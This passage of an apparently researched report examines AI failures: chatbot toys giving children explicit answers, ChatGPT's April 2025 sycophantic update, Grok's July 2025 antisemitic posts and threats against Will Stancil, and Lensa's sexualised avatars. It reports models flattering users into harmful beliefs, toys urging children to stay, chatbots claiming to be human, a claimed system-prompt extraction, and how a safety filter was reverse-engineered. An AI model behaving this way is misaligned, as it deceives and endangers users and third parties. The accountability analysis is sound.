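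Excluding minors' accounts from the sale only partly answers the main objection. A child who registered as an adult may be counted as one. Jones also points out that the buyer would get AI models the company may have built from data it had no right to collect or use. Removing an account from the sale does not remove what a model has already learned from that account's conversations.

### Chatbot toys in November 2026

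Toymakers have put chatbots into products for much younger children, usually by connecting a soft toy to a language model designed for adults. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, first tested such toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One toy discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas that the testers had not mentioned, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Two toys sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving.

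A year later the group tested seven toys, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports the results. The GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous household objects. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on, like the safeguards of the three open models in Salmani and Lewis's experiments.

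Alilo had failed the 2025 test too, and said that December it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". FoloToy's Kumma teddy bear had also failed in 2025, and the company temporarily suspended sales. In 2026 Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The fault can evidently be reduced in this kind of product, but without the second test parents could not have known which company's promises to believe.

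Adults asked the questions in these tests, and a three-year-old is unlikely to ask many of them. The results show that a toy can give such answers, but not how often children hear them. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) cites a January 2026 assessment by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which more than a quarter of AI toys' replies were unsuitable for children. That share also depends heavily on what the testers asked.

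*AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a different fault in My Baby Bunny, a £75 plush toy sold in the UK. A BBC reporter asked the toy to define the word "sexual". It apparently misheard her, replied "I can't help with killing you", and advised her to call the emergency services. This looks like a safety response to a request that nobody had made, and it could frighten a small child. The error probably began in the speech recognition, so testing the language model with typed questions would have missed it. The BBC could not find out who made the toy, so nobody could explain the reply or fix it.

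Many similar toys remain on sale. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, counted at least 28 on the UK market with no evidence of safety testing. Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys flagged in the American tests. But a coalition of more than 155 child safety groups and experts found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. On 23 November, the coalition asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales until independent tests show that the toys are safe. Both companies replied with general statements about safety and compliance with the law.

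One plush bunny for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT, although OpenAI's terms require users to be at least 13. As with My AI, a model tested mainly for adults reached children through another company's product. In a March 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) asked why OpenAI, which advises caution about exposing children to ChatGPT, would work with the toymaker Mattel.

### Laws and inquiries

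California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, specifically regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

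The law's rule on sexual content is fairly narrow. When operators know a user is a minor, they must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. The "romantic or sensual" conversations in Meta's old standards might well fall outside this wording. Because the rule covers only known minors, a company that knows less about its users' ages has fewer duties. From July 2027, operators must also report annually on matters such as how often they referred users to crisis services.

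A service could display a notice beside the conversation saying that its chatbot is an AI while the chatbot itself claims to be human. In early November 2026, Phillips, a law scholar, asked several companion chatbots whether they were human. Two characters on Character.AI and one on Nastia, a rival service, said yes, while Pi, another chatbot, said that it was an AI.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, limit children's use of them and make money from engagement. The seven were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC issued the orders under its power to gather information for studies, which it can use without suspecting a company of breaking the law. The orders are therefore weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the earlier My AI referral, but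 the answers could show how much testing the companies did.

States have been quicker to go to court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Phillips compares his claims with Kentucky's allegation that Character.AI experimented on the public. Both states' claims remain allegations.

In the UK, 52 MPs and peers want chatbot toys withdrawn from sale until their makers can prove they are safe, according to *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026). They have also asked for a ban on such toys for under-16s. The government's call for evidence on how toy safety rules should cover AI closed on 6 October 2026. The European Union's new toy safety rules require makers to assess the mental health risks of connected toys. This requirement would be difficult to enforce against a maker that the BBC could not identify.

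## Two faulty updates to live chatbots: ChatGPT in April 2025 and Grok in July 2025

Developers keep changing chatbots after release, so a test result describes only the version tested. Adding a few sentences of instructions can make the result out of date. In April 2025 a round of fine-tuning made OpenAI's ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage some harmful beliefs. In July a code change added old instructions to xAI's Grok, which then praised Hitler on X (formerly Twitter). Both companies later explained in some detail what had gone wrong.

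### How user ratings changed ChatGPT

OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes asking for feedback on an outline, which ChatGPT called "absolutely pivotal". When another user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential.

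Some of ChatGPT's replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI acknowledged that the new version also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The ChatGPT update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

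Suppose, for example, that the model writes a frank reply and a flattering one, and each reply's total reward is a weighted average of the main signal and the user rating.

| Reply | Main signal | User rating | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores highest once ratings count for more than a third of the total score. Training then makes similar replies more likely, and the flattery can spread from conversations about business plans to those about delusions or self-harm.

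OpenAI has not published the real weights. It called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company's teams examined the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

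The system prompt may also have contributed. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt during the episode and again after OpenAI withdrew the update. According to Goldman, the first text contained an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the second contained a warning against "sycophantic flattery". OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders could not verify either text. The comparison also does not show whether the line about the user's vibe was new in April or had been there for months without causing much trouble.

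### What OpenAI's tests showed

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks on the update before the launch, and most of the results were good.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests (benchmarks) | Generally good, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| Trial on a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |

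Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the user trial. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day.

This trial was a poor check on the new training because both the added reward signal and the trial relied on users' approval. Testing HH on ten times as many users would have measured their preference more precisely but would still not have revealed the fault.

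The accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. One member of that team said that HH had felt off, and the team found it too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in exaggerated terms. Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but used vaguer words in their formal report. Either way, the people who decided on the launch knew that some experienced testers had doubts.

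OpenAI launched the April 2025 ChatGPT update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The number of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of success by then, so the trial result probably influenced the decision heavily. The testers' concerns were only impressions, and OpenAI had no score to weigh against the favourable ones.

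OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy before it released the April 2025 update. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's own guidelines for its models discouraged the behaviour, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made any of this work part of its launch process. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, concludes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the right tests. He also asks what such tests would have shown.

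A sycophancy test can be too easy. Adler told Goldman that training against flattery might teach a model to avoid sycophancy only "when it'll be obvious". Such a model could pass a test full of absurd business ideas and still agree with a user who builds up a delusion over several weeks.

### The rollback and OpenAI's later changes

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so the update reached a very large number of users within a few days.

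The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Like the update that was withdrawn, it had been launched without a test for sycophancy. OpenAI described GG's replies as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. The company did not want to go back further because it would lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

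The harm done by the April update is hard to estimate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. But these cases cover a much longer period than the few days the update was in use, and Altman had received puzzling emails from users about their extraordinary conversations as early as March. The update probably made an existing problem worse. As with the deaths linked to Character.AI, the cases alone cannot show how many crises the chatbot caused.

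In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception stop a launch, even when user trials looked good. It said it would give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known faults. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

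OpenAI's GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating than earlier models and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. However, Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

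OpenAI also began to look for the harm in its own data. Before 2025, its investigators had searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. After GPT-5's release, the company examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which is 560,000 people out of 800 million weekly users. The figure includes people whose illness had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

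OpenAI also faced commercial pressure that worked against its safety changes. Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, which included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly" or "candid".

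### Grok's posts on 8 July

When a user on X tags Grok in a post, the chatbot replies with a post that anyone can read. xAI had already had trouble with Grok's instructions twice in 2025, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, an "unauthorized modification" made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about baseball or taxes. xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

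On 8 July Grok wrote a series of antisemitic posts. Many were about a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed by floods in Texas "future fascists". Grok linked the surname to a supposed pattern of Jewish activism against white people. When a user asked which historical figure should deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and in another post it approved of the methods of the Holocaust. It also called itself "MechaHitler". CBS News found that Grok sometimes admitted it had misidentified the person in a screenshot as Steinberg, then made more antisemitic remarks in the same conversation.

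Other posts threatened Will Stancil, a 39-year-old lawyer and political commentator in Minnesota who had about 100,000 followers and many opponents on X. At users' request, Grok wrote graphic descriptions of raping him and instructions for breaking into his home. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025) notes that a gunman had killed a Minnesota lawmaker weeks earlier. The detailed break-in instructions could have helped someone attack Stancil, whatever the users who requested them intended.

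Stancil said that Grok had refused similar requests before the update, according to a local news report in the AI Incident Database. He compared xAI to the owner of a roller coaster who removes the seat belts. He said he was considering legal action and told a local television station that the threats were the predictable result of Musk's "policy decision", according to TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk*.

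Nobody has published a count of the harmful posts. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts in the last week of August 2025 that asked Grok for a reply. Grok answered about 62% of such requests over a three-month period. At those rates, it would normally write about 420,000 replies in 16 hours. Traffic in July may well have been lower, because xAI opened the feature to all X users only in August. Half of the replies they sampled had 20 views or fewer after two days, so a public chatbot can write many harmful posts that few people see.

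### xAI's explanation

xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the statement, and *Groks instructies*, an unofficial web page, reproduces it at greater length. The company described a fault that developed as follows.

1. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that feeds text to Grok on X. The update unintentionally added a set of old instructions that the company had stopped using.
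2. When a user tagged Grok, the model received these instructions together with the posts it was answering.
3. The instructions called for a reply "just like a human" that was engaging and reflected the tone of the post. Another line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
4. In threads that contained hate speech, the model followed the tone of the earlier posts when it should have refused or disagreed.

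Each hostile reply also became part of the public thread, so it could influence Grok's next reply there.

xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the change. To find the cause, its engineers ran ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault disappears. They blamed the lines about tone, about replying like a human and about political correctness.

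This explanation is plausible. Tantucci and Culpeper had found that ChatGPT copied the rudeness of parking disputes without being told to, and an explicit instruction could easily strengthen that tendency. xAI also said that no other service using its models was affected, so the same model apparently behaved acceptably without the added lines, though those services also did not have it answer strangers' arguments on X. xAI did not publish the results of its ablations, so outsiders cannot tell how much each line contributed.

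### Objections to xAI's account

xAI had changed Grok's instructions deliberately only days before the accident. Musk had complained in June that the chatbot was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that it had improved "significantly". Over that weekend the company added two lines to its published system prompt. Grok was to assume that subjective views from the media were biased, and it was not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them.

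Outsiders noticed the new lines before the worst posts made the news. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about the chatbot's politics. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, attributed the shift to the revised prompt. xAI's apology focused on the old instructions and did not list the two new lines among the causes. The new lines may have made matters worse, but they were in use before the code change, so they cannot alone explain why Grok's behaviour got so much worse on 8 July.

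Tests for the *New York Times* showed that changing Grok's system prompts could shift its political answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to the model with each of its past system prompts. By 11 July, changes to the prompts had moved more than half of the answers to the right, though answers on subjects such as abortion still leaned left. The tests measured political slant, which does not by itself explain why Grok praised Hitler.

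The published prompts were also incomplete. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line xAI blamed, about offending people who are politically correct, appears nowhere in the published history. The gap would be innocent if the old instructions dated from before May, when xAI promised to publish its prompts, but anyone reading the published file on 8 July would still not have seen the text that was causing the trouble. Willison recommended that xAI update the file automatically whenever it changes a prompt, since copying by hand was clearly not working.

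Grok may not have been copying users' tone in every post either. The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok itself had started one widely shared antisemitic exchange, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Engadget also found Nazi references that no user had prompted. Grok could read other posts on X while answering, so it may have picked up extremist text from outside the thread. Or the line in its prompt about giving offence may have been enough on its own to produce these posts.

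Musk gave two explanations of his own. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports that on 12 July, after the apology, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model. The foundation model is the network before the operator adds instructions. xAI had just said the cause was independent of that model.

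These explanations can both be true. An instruction to match the tone of a hateful thread can produce hateful posts only if the model is able to write them and does not refuse, and more thorough fine-tuning might have led it to refuse. The added lines explain why the posts began on 8 July, and weak training would explain why so little text could cause them.

Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, thought the cause could matter in court. In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), he distinguished between users who trick a chatbot into saying terrible things and a company whose instructions were flawed from the start. The distinction is less clear for the threats against Stancil, because users asked for them and Grok had apparently stopped refusing.

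### Testing an update before and after release

The two faults arose at different points in the product, which affected how easily the companies could find and remove them.

| | ChatGPT, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Fine-tuning, with a new reward signal from user ratings | Old instructions added by a code update |
| Time in use | Several days | About 16 hours |
| Who could read the replies | The user | Anyone on X |
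| Tests of the change | Good scores, with testers' doubts overruled | None reported |
| First response | New system prompt, then a rollback | Bot switched off and instructions deleted |

An engineer can quickly test whether an instruction caused a fault by deleting it and running the same posts again. Separating the effects of several fine-tuning changes is much slower because it usually means training more versions of the model. This may be why xAI named particular lines within days, while OpenAI could say only that a combination of changes had probably caused the fault.

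Faults take longer to notice when a chatbot's replies are private. To find problems with ChatGPT, OpenAI depended on its usage data and on users who posted their conversations elsewhere, and a person who believed the flattery had no reason to complain. Grok's posts were immediately visible to journalists and xAI's staff, but also to people who might act on the advice about Stancil's house. Stancil could see the posts about him but could not prevent them.

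xAI does have a testing procedure. It said that it evaluates each new model alone, then connects it to Grok's system prompt and tools and tests the whole system, with red teaming and a range of imitation X users. It did not say whether the code update of 7 July went through any of this. A procedure designed for new models could easily miss such an update, since the model was the same as the day before.

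xAI would not have needed a large test to find the fault. If the added instructions led to a hateful reply in one of every hundred hostile threads, then by the rule of three, testing 300 such threads would have given xAI a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A fault that users trigger repeatedly within hours is much easier to find than a message as rare as Gemini's to Vidhay Reddy, provided the developer tests every change to the product and includes hostile threads. After the incident, xAI replayed the threads that had caused the bad posts to confirm that its repair worked. It also reported that it had added monitoring and new pre-release checks.

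xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after it had switched the bot off. Users soon found that the model searched X for Musk's views when they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company acknowledged this and changed the system prompt again on 15 July. The same day, a week after the posts about Hitler, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

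The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) credited xAI with regularly publishing its full system prompts, while OpenAI published none for its leading models. Publication lets outsiders spot a risky instruction, as Hansen did, but it does not replace testing the finished product. It also could not prevent the sexualised edits of real people's photographs that Grok later produced.

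## Lensa's sexualised portraits of women in 2022

In late November 2022 the photo app Lensa began selling Magic Avatars, packs of AI portraits based on a customer's selfies. Many women who uploaded ordinary photographs of themselves clothed received portraits showing them topless or in sexual poses. Lensa's maker, Prisma Labs, blamed the web images used to train the underlying model. Good evidence supports that explanation, but Prisma's own choices mattered too, including the styles it offered women and men and the apparent lack of an effective filter at launch.

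*A.I. is holding a mirror to our society* (Miltner, 2024), a study of 135 press articles about Lensa, reports that people installed the app more than 13.5 million times after the launch and spent over $29 million on it in 12 days. A pack of 50 portraits cost $3.99 and a pack of 200 cost $7.99.

### How Lensa made a portrait

Lensa used Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI had released in August 2022 for anyone to download. Prisma Labs' *Lensa's Magic Avatars Explained* describes most of the process of generating the portraits, and Artnet News adds that each portrait style had its own prompts.

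1. The user uploads 10 to 20 photos and selects "male", "female" or "other".
2. Lensa makes a copy of Stable Diffusion and fine-tunes it on these photos, which takes about ten minutes. The copy learns the user's features but keeps most of what the original model learned from the web.
3. Lensa runs its preset prompts through the copy, which generates 50 to 200 portraits.
4. A safety filter checks the portraits. Prisma announced this step only on 13 December, about two weeks after the launch.
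5. Lensa deletes the photos and the copy. A user who buys another pack starts again from the original model.

Sexualisation can enter at any of the first four steps. Prisma recommended headshots and advised against full-body pictures, so the copy usually learned a face and made up a body from the pictures of women in Stable Diffusion's training data. Ars Technica's *Lensa AI app causes a stir with sexy "Magic Avatar" images* (2022) suggests that the results also depended on how closely a woman resembled a particular actress, celebrity or model in that data. If many training pictures of similar faces were pornographic, even a neutral prompt could produce a nude.

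Prisma wrote the preset prompts itself, and they probably differed by gender. For The Cut's *Why Do All My AI Avatars Have Huge Boobs?*, Mia Mercado bought one pack for herself and another for her husband. Each had ten styles, but only Anime, Stylish and Cosmic appeared in both. Her other styles included Fairy Princess, Fantasy and Kawaii (Japanese for "cute"), while his included Astronaut, Superhero and Sci-fi. A fairy princess prompt leaves the clothing much more open than an astronaut prompt, which almost guarantees a spacesuit.

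If a filter is missing or too weak, the user receives whatever the earlier steps have produced.

### Tests by journalists

Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter for MIT Technology Review, received 100 portraits from Lensa. Sixteen were topless, and another 14 showed her in "extremely skimpy clothes" and sexual poses. Heikkilä has Asian heritage, and many of the pictures showed generic Asian women who looked little like her. A colleague with Chinese heritage got similar results, while a white colleague's portraits included only a couple of nudes.

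Other women who tested Lensa counted their results less carefully. *'Magic' AI Avatars Are Already Losing Their Charm*, by Sara Ashley O'Brien (*Wall Street Journal*, 2022), describes how Sarah White, a technology executive, bought three packs to find out why her portraits were so sexual. For one pack, she used only pictures of her face. A reporter for dot.LA, a technology news site, bought nearly 1,000 portraits over a few days.

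| Person in the photos | Portraits | Sexualised results |
|---|---|---|
| Heikkilä | 100 | 16 topless, 14 more in skimpy clothes and sexual poses |
| Mercado | 100 | About a quarter with an enlarged chest |
| Mercado's husband | 100 | None |
| White | 350 | "A number" topless |
| dot.LA reporter | Nearly 1,000 | Many topless or with revealing cleavage, especially in later packs |

The dot.LA reporter thought the app was getting better at picturing her without clothes. Prisma denied that the problem was growing. Lensa went back to the original model for each pack, so the change she saw is more likely to have come from different photos or chance than from learning.

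Olivia Snow, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in *Wired* that Lensa had produced nudes from headshots. She then uploaded photographs from her own childhood. According to Jezebel, the results included nudes that combined a childlike face with an adult body. Prisma replied that Snow had intentionally violated its terms of use, which allow only photos of adults. She had, but the app relied on a tick-box to keep children's photographs out, and its standard prompts could sexualise a child even when the user had asked for nothing sexual.

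Alaina Demopoulos of the *Guardian* tried Lensa on photographs of three well-known feminists: the aviator Amelia Earhart, the writer Betty Friedan and the politician Shirley Chisholm. Most of the photographs dated from the women's middle age. *Lensa AI portrait app may be using old beauty standards*, by Chiriguayo and Ta, quotes Demopoulos's description of the results, in which Lensa showed Earhart naked on a bed and made Friedan look like a young nymph.

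None of these trials can show how often Lensa produced nudes. The testers used different photos, bought different numbers of portraits and had no common definition of a sexualised picture. People with unremarkable portraits also had less reason to write about them. Since all the portraits in a pack come from one fine-tuned copy of the model, 100 portraits of one woman are a much weaker test than one portrait each of 100 women.

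*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a study of image models, tests for sexualisation in a more controlled way. Its prompts combine 34 everyday objects and places, such as a pizza, a bus or a park, with a range of genders and races. Every group appears in the same scenes, so the scenes cannot explain a consistent difference in nudity between groups.

Some Lensa testers made a similar comparison by changing the gender setting. With "male" selected, Heikkilä got pictures of herself in clothes and neutral poses, sometimes in a doctor's or chef's white coat. The dot.LA reporter got pictures of herself in spacesuits. The person in the photos had not changed, so the difference probably came from the prompts, as Heikkilä also suspected in a newsletter for MIT Technology Review (2022). But both women still got some female nudes with the male setting. These more likely came from Stable Diffusion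 itself than from Prisma's prompts.

### Pornography in the training data

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned web pictures from the organisation LAION. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) had examined an earlier LAION collection of about 414 million pictures. They typed ordinary words into its search page, and words with even a weak link to women, such as "aunty" or "Latina", returned pornography.

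The search software might have been at fault, so the researchers also checked the data directly. Among all the entries whose captions contained one of three words, they counted those with a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or web address. The last column of the table compares this count with LAION's own automatic label for explicit pictures.

| Word in the caption | Entries | Share with a listed term | Share of those that LAION labelled explicit |
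|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% | 1.4% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 8.6% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 9.9% |

LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the whole collection was explicit. Even if that was right, the share was much higher for some words. But the count is crude. If it included parts of words, it would have counted "photo" for containing "hot" and "Essex" for containing "sex". LAION's labels may therefore have missed less than the table suggests. Birhane and colleagues also gave no comparable figures for words about men. The pornography that their searches returned is better evidence than the percentages.

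Repetition can strengthen such associations. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a follow-up audit, cites a finding that nearly 30% of the entries in a later English-language LAION collection were duplicates. Stability AI removed frequently repeated pictures when it prepared Stable Diffusion 2.0, which came out in the same month as Magic Avatars.

Stable Diffusion also depends on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. Aylin Caliskan, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues tested CLIP and image generators that use it. In one test, CLIP models were more likely to match sexual descriptions with pictures of female scientists, doctors and executives than with pictures of men in those jobs. In another, they prompted image generators with only a child's age and sex. An automatic classifier labelled up to 73% of the resulting pictures of girls as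 sexualised, compared with at most 9% for boys.

Nationality had a large effect too. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's pictures, again made with neutral prompts, had an average "sexy" score of 0.11 for women from the UK and 0.63 for Latin American women. The scores for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru would have been higher if Stable Diffusion's filter had not blocked 17 of the 150 pictures. This gap resembles the difference between Heikkilä's portraits and her white colleague's, and it arose without any fine-tuning or prompts from Prisma.

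Mistakes in Stable Diffusion's pictures of naked men also point to the training data. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) found that 54% of such pictures cut the man off at the waist and some showed him with female genitals, while pictures of naked women always showed female anatomy. The models had probably learned from far more pictures of naked women than of naked men, which may also be why Lensa sometimes produced female nudes with the male setting.

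Together, these studies are strong evidence that the sexualisation was present in Stable Diffusion before Prisma used it. They did not test Lensa's fine-tuned copies or its prompts, so they cannot show how much Prisma added to it.

### Stable Diffusion's safety filter

A Stability AI spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the original model came with a safety filter, and that Lensa did not appear to have used it, since it would have removed the nudes. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) had worked out from the public code how the filter worked.

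1. CLIP converts the finished picture into a long list of numbers, or vector.
2. The program compares this vector, a, with a stored vector, b, for each of 17 unwanted concepts. It calculates their cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. It also compares the picture with three "special care" concepts. If the picture is close to one of these, the program lowers the thresholds for the 17 others.
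4. If the similarity to any of the 17 concepts is above its threshold, the program replaces the picture with a black one.

The developers had published the vectors but not the words they encoded. To recover the words, Rando and colleagues ran a long list of candidates through CLIP and looked for matching vectors. They found exact matches for 15 of the 17 concepts and very close ones for the other two. All 17 were sexual, and the three special-care concepts described children. The filter therefore did not screen for violence, even when the picture showed a child.

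The filter also made mistakes with nudity. A naked person may have little effect on the vector of a picture full of other details, and one such scene got past the filter about half the time. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers asked for the same scene with Joe Biden.

Stability AI's explanation that the filter was off is probably right, because Heikkilä's pack included 16 topless portraits. A portrait usually has one subject and few other details, so this filter should have caught topless ones fairly easily. They do not prove that it was off, since the filter missed some nudity even when it was on. It might have been less help with her other 14 sexualised portraits, in which she wore at least some clothes.

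Stability AI released the model to researchers only 12 days before releasing it to the public, and the developers added the filter just three days before the public release. Rando and colleagues argued that removing sexual pictures from the training data would probably work much better than any filter on the generated images.

### Prisma's explanations

Andrey Usoltsev, Prisma's chief executive, first told TechCrunch that nudes "can't be produced accidentally" and required "intentional misconduct", such as uploading nude photos. Business Insider's *Lensa AI's owner says the company's face-changing tech can be tricked* (2022) contrasted this with reports from dozens of users, mostly women, who said they had uploaded no such photos.

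Prisma then emphasised the training data more, saying that the model had learned from unfiltered internet content and reflected the biases of the people who made that content. It added that neither Prisma nor Stability AI "could consciously apply any representation biases". Prisma's FAQ, quoted in Popular Science's *The good and the bad of Lensa's AI portraits*, also stated that "occasional sexualization" affected all genders in different ways.

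The research on LAION and CLIP supports the first part of this defence, but a company can add to a bias without intending to. Stability AI had warned that its model could reproduce social biases and "produce unsafe content", and LAION had advised against using its data for finished products. Prisma still built a product on the model, chose different styles for women and men, and sold the results before announcing a nudity filter. Ryan Steed, who studied bias in image generators at Carnegie Mellon University, told Heikkilä that somebody has to choose the data and decide whether to reduce its biases. BBC Science Focus' *Stop blaming Avatar-generating AI for needlessly sexualised images* also held the creators responsible.

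Miltner found that the press heavily criticised the sexualised portraits but mostly accepted Prisma's account of their cause. Articles blamed Stable Diffusion and the web almost exclusively. In Miltner's view, this made the harm seem unavoidable and suited the companies that profit from such products.

The claim about all genders is weaker. Prisma supported it by sending dot.LA pictures of shirtless men with muscular stomachs. Men may well dislike receiving such portraits, but a topless picture of a woman is usually far more embarrassing if others see it. But the artist Jake Elwes told the *Wall Street Journal* that the portraits gave some trans men and women "trans euphoria" by emphasising their chosen gender. That is a reason to offer such styles to people who want them, though the styles do not require nudity.

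### The December filter and two retests

According to Polygon's *Lensa's viral AI art creations were bound to hypersexualize users* (2022), Prisma announced on 13 December that it had adjusted several of Stable Diffusion's parameters to make nudes less likely and had added a program to blur any that still appeared.

Polygon's reporter tried the app that day with 19 photographs. One of the 100 portraits showed unexpected cleavage, but none was nude. The same day, Ars Technica uploaded 15 photographs of a woman and saw no obvious sexualisation.

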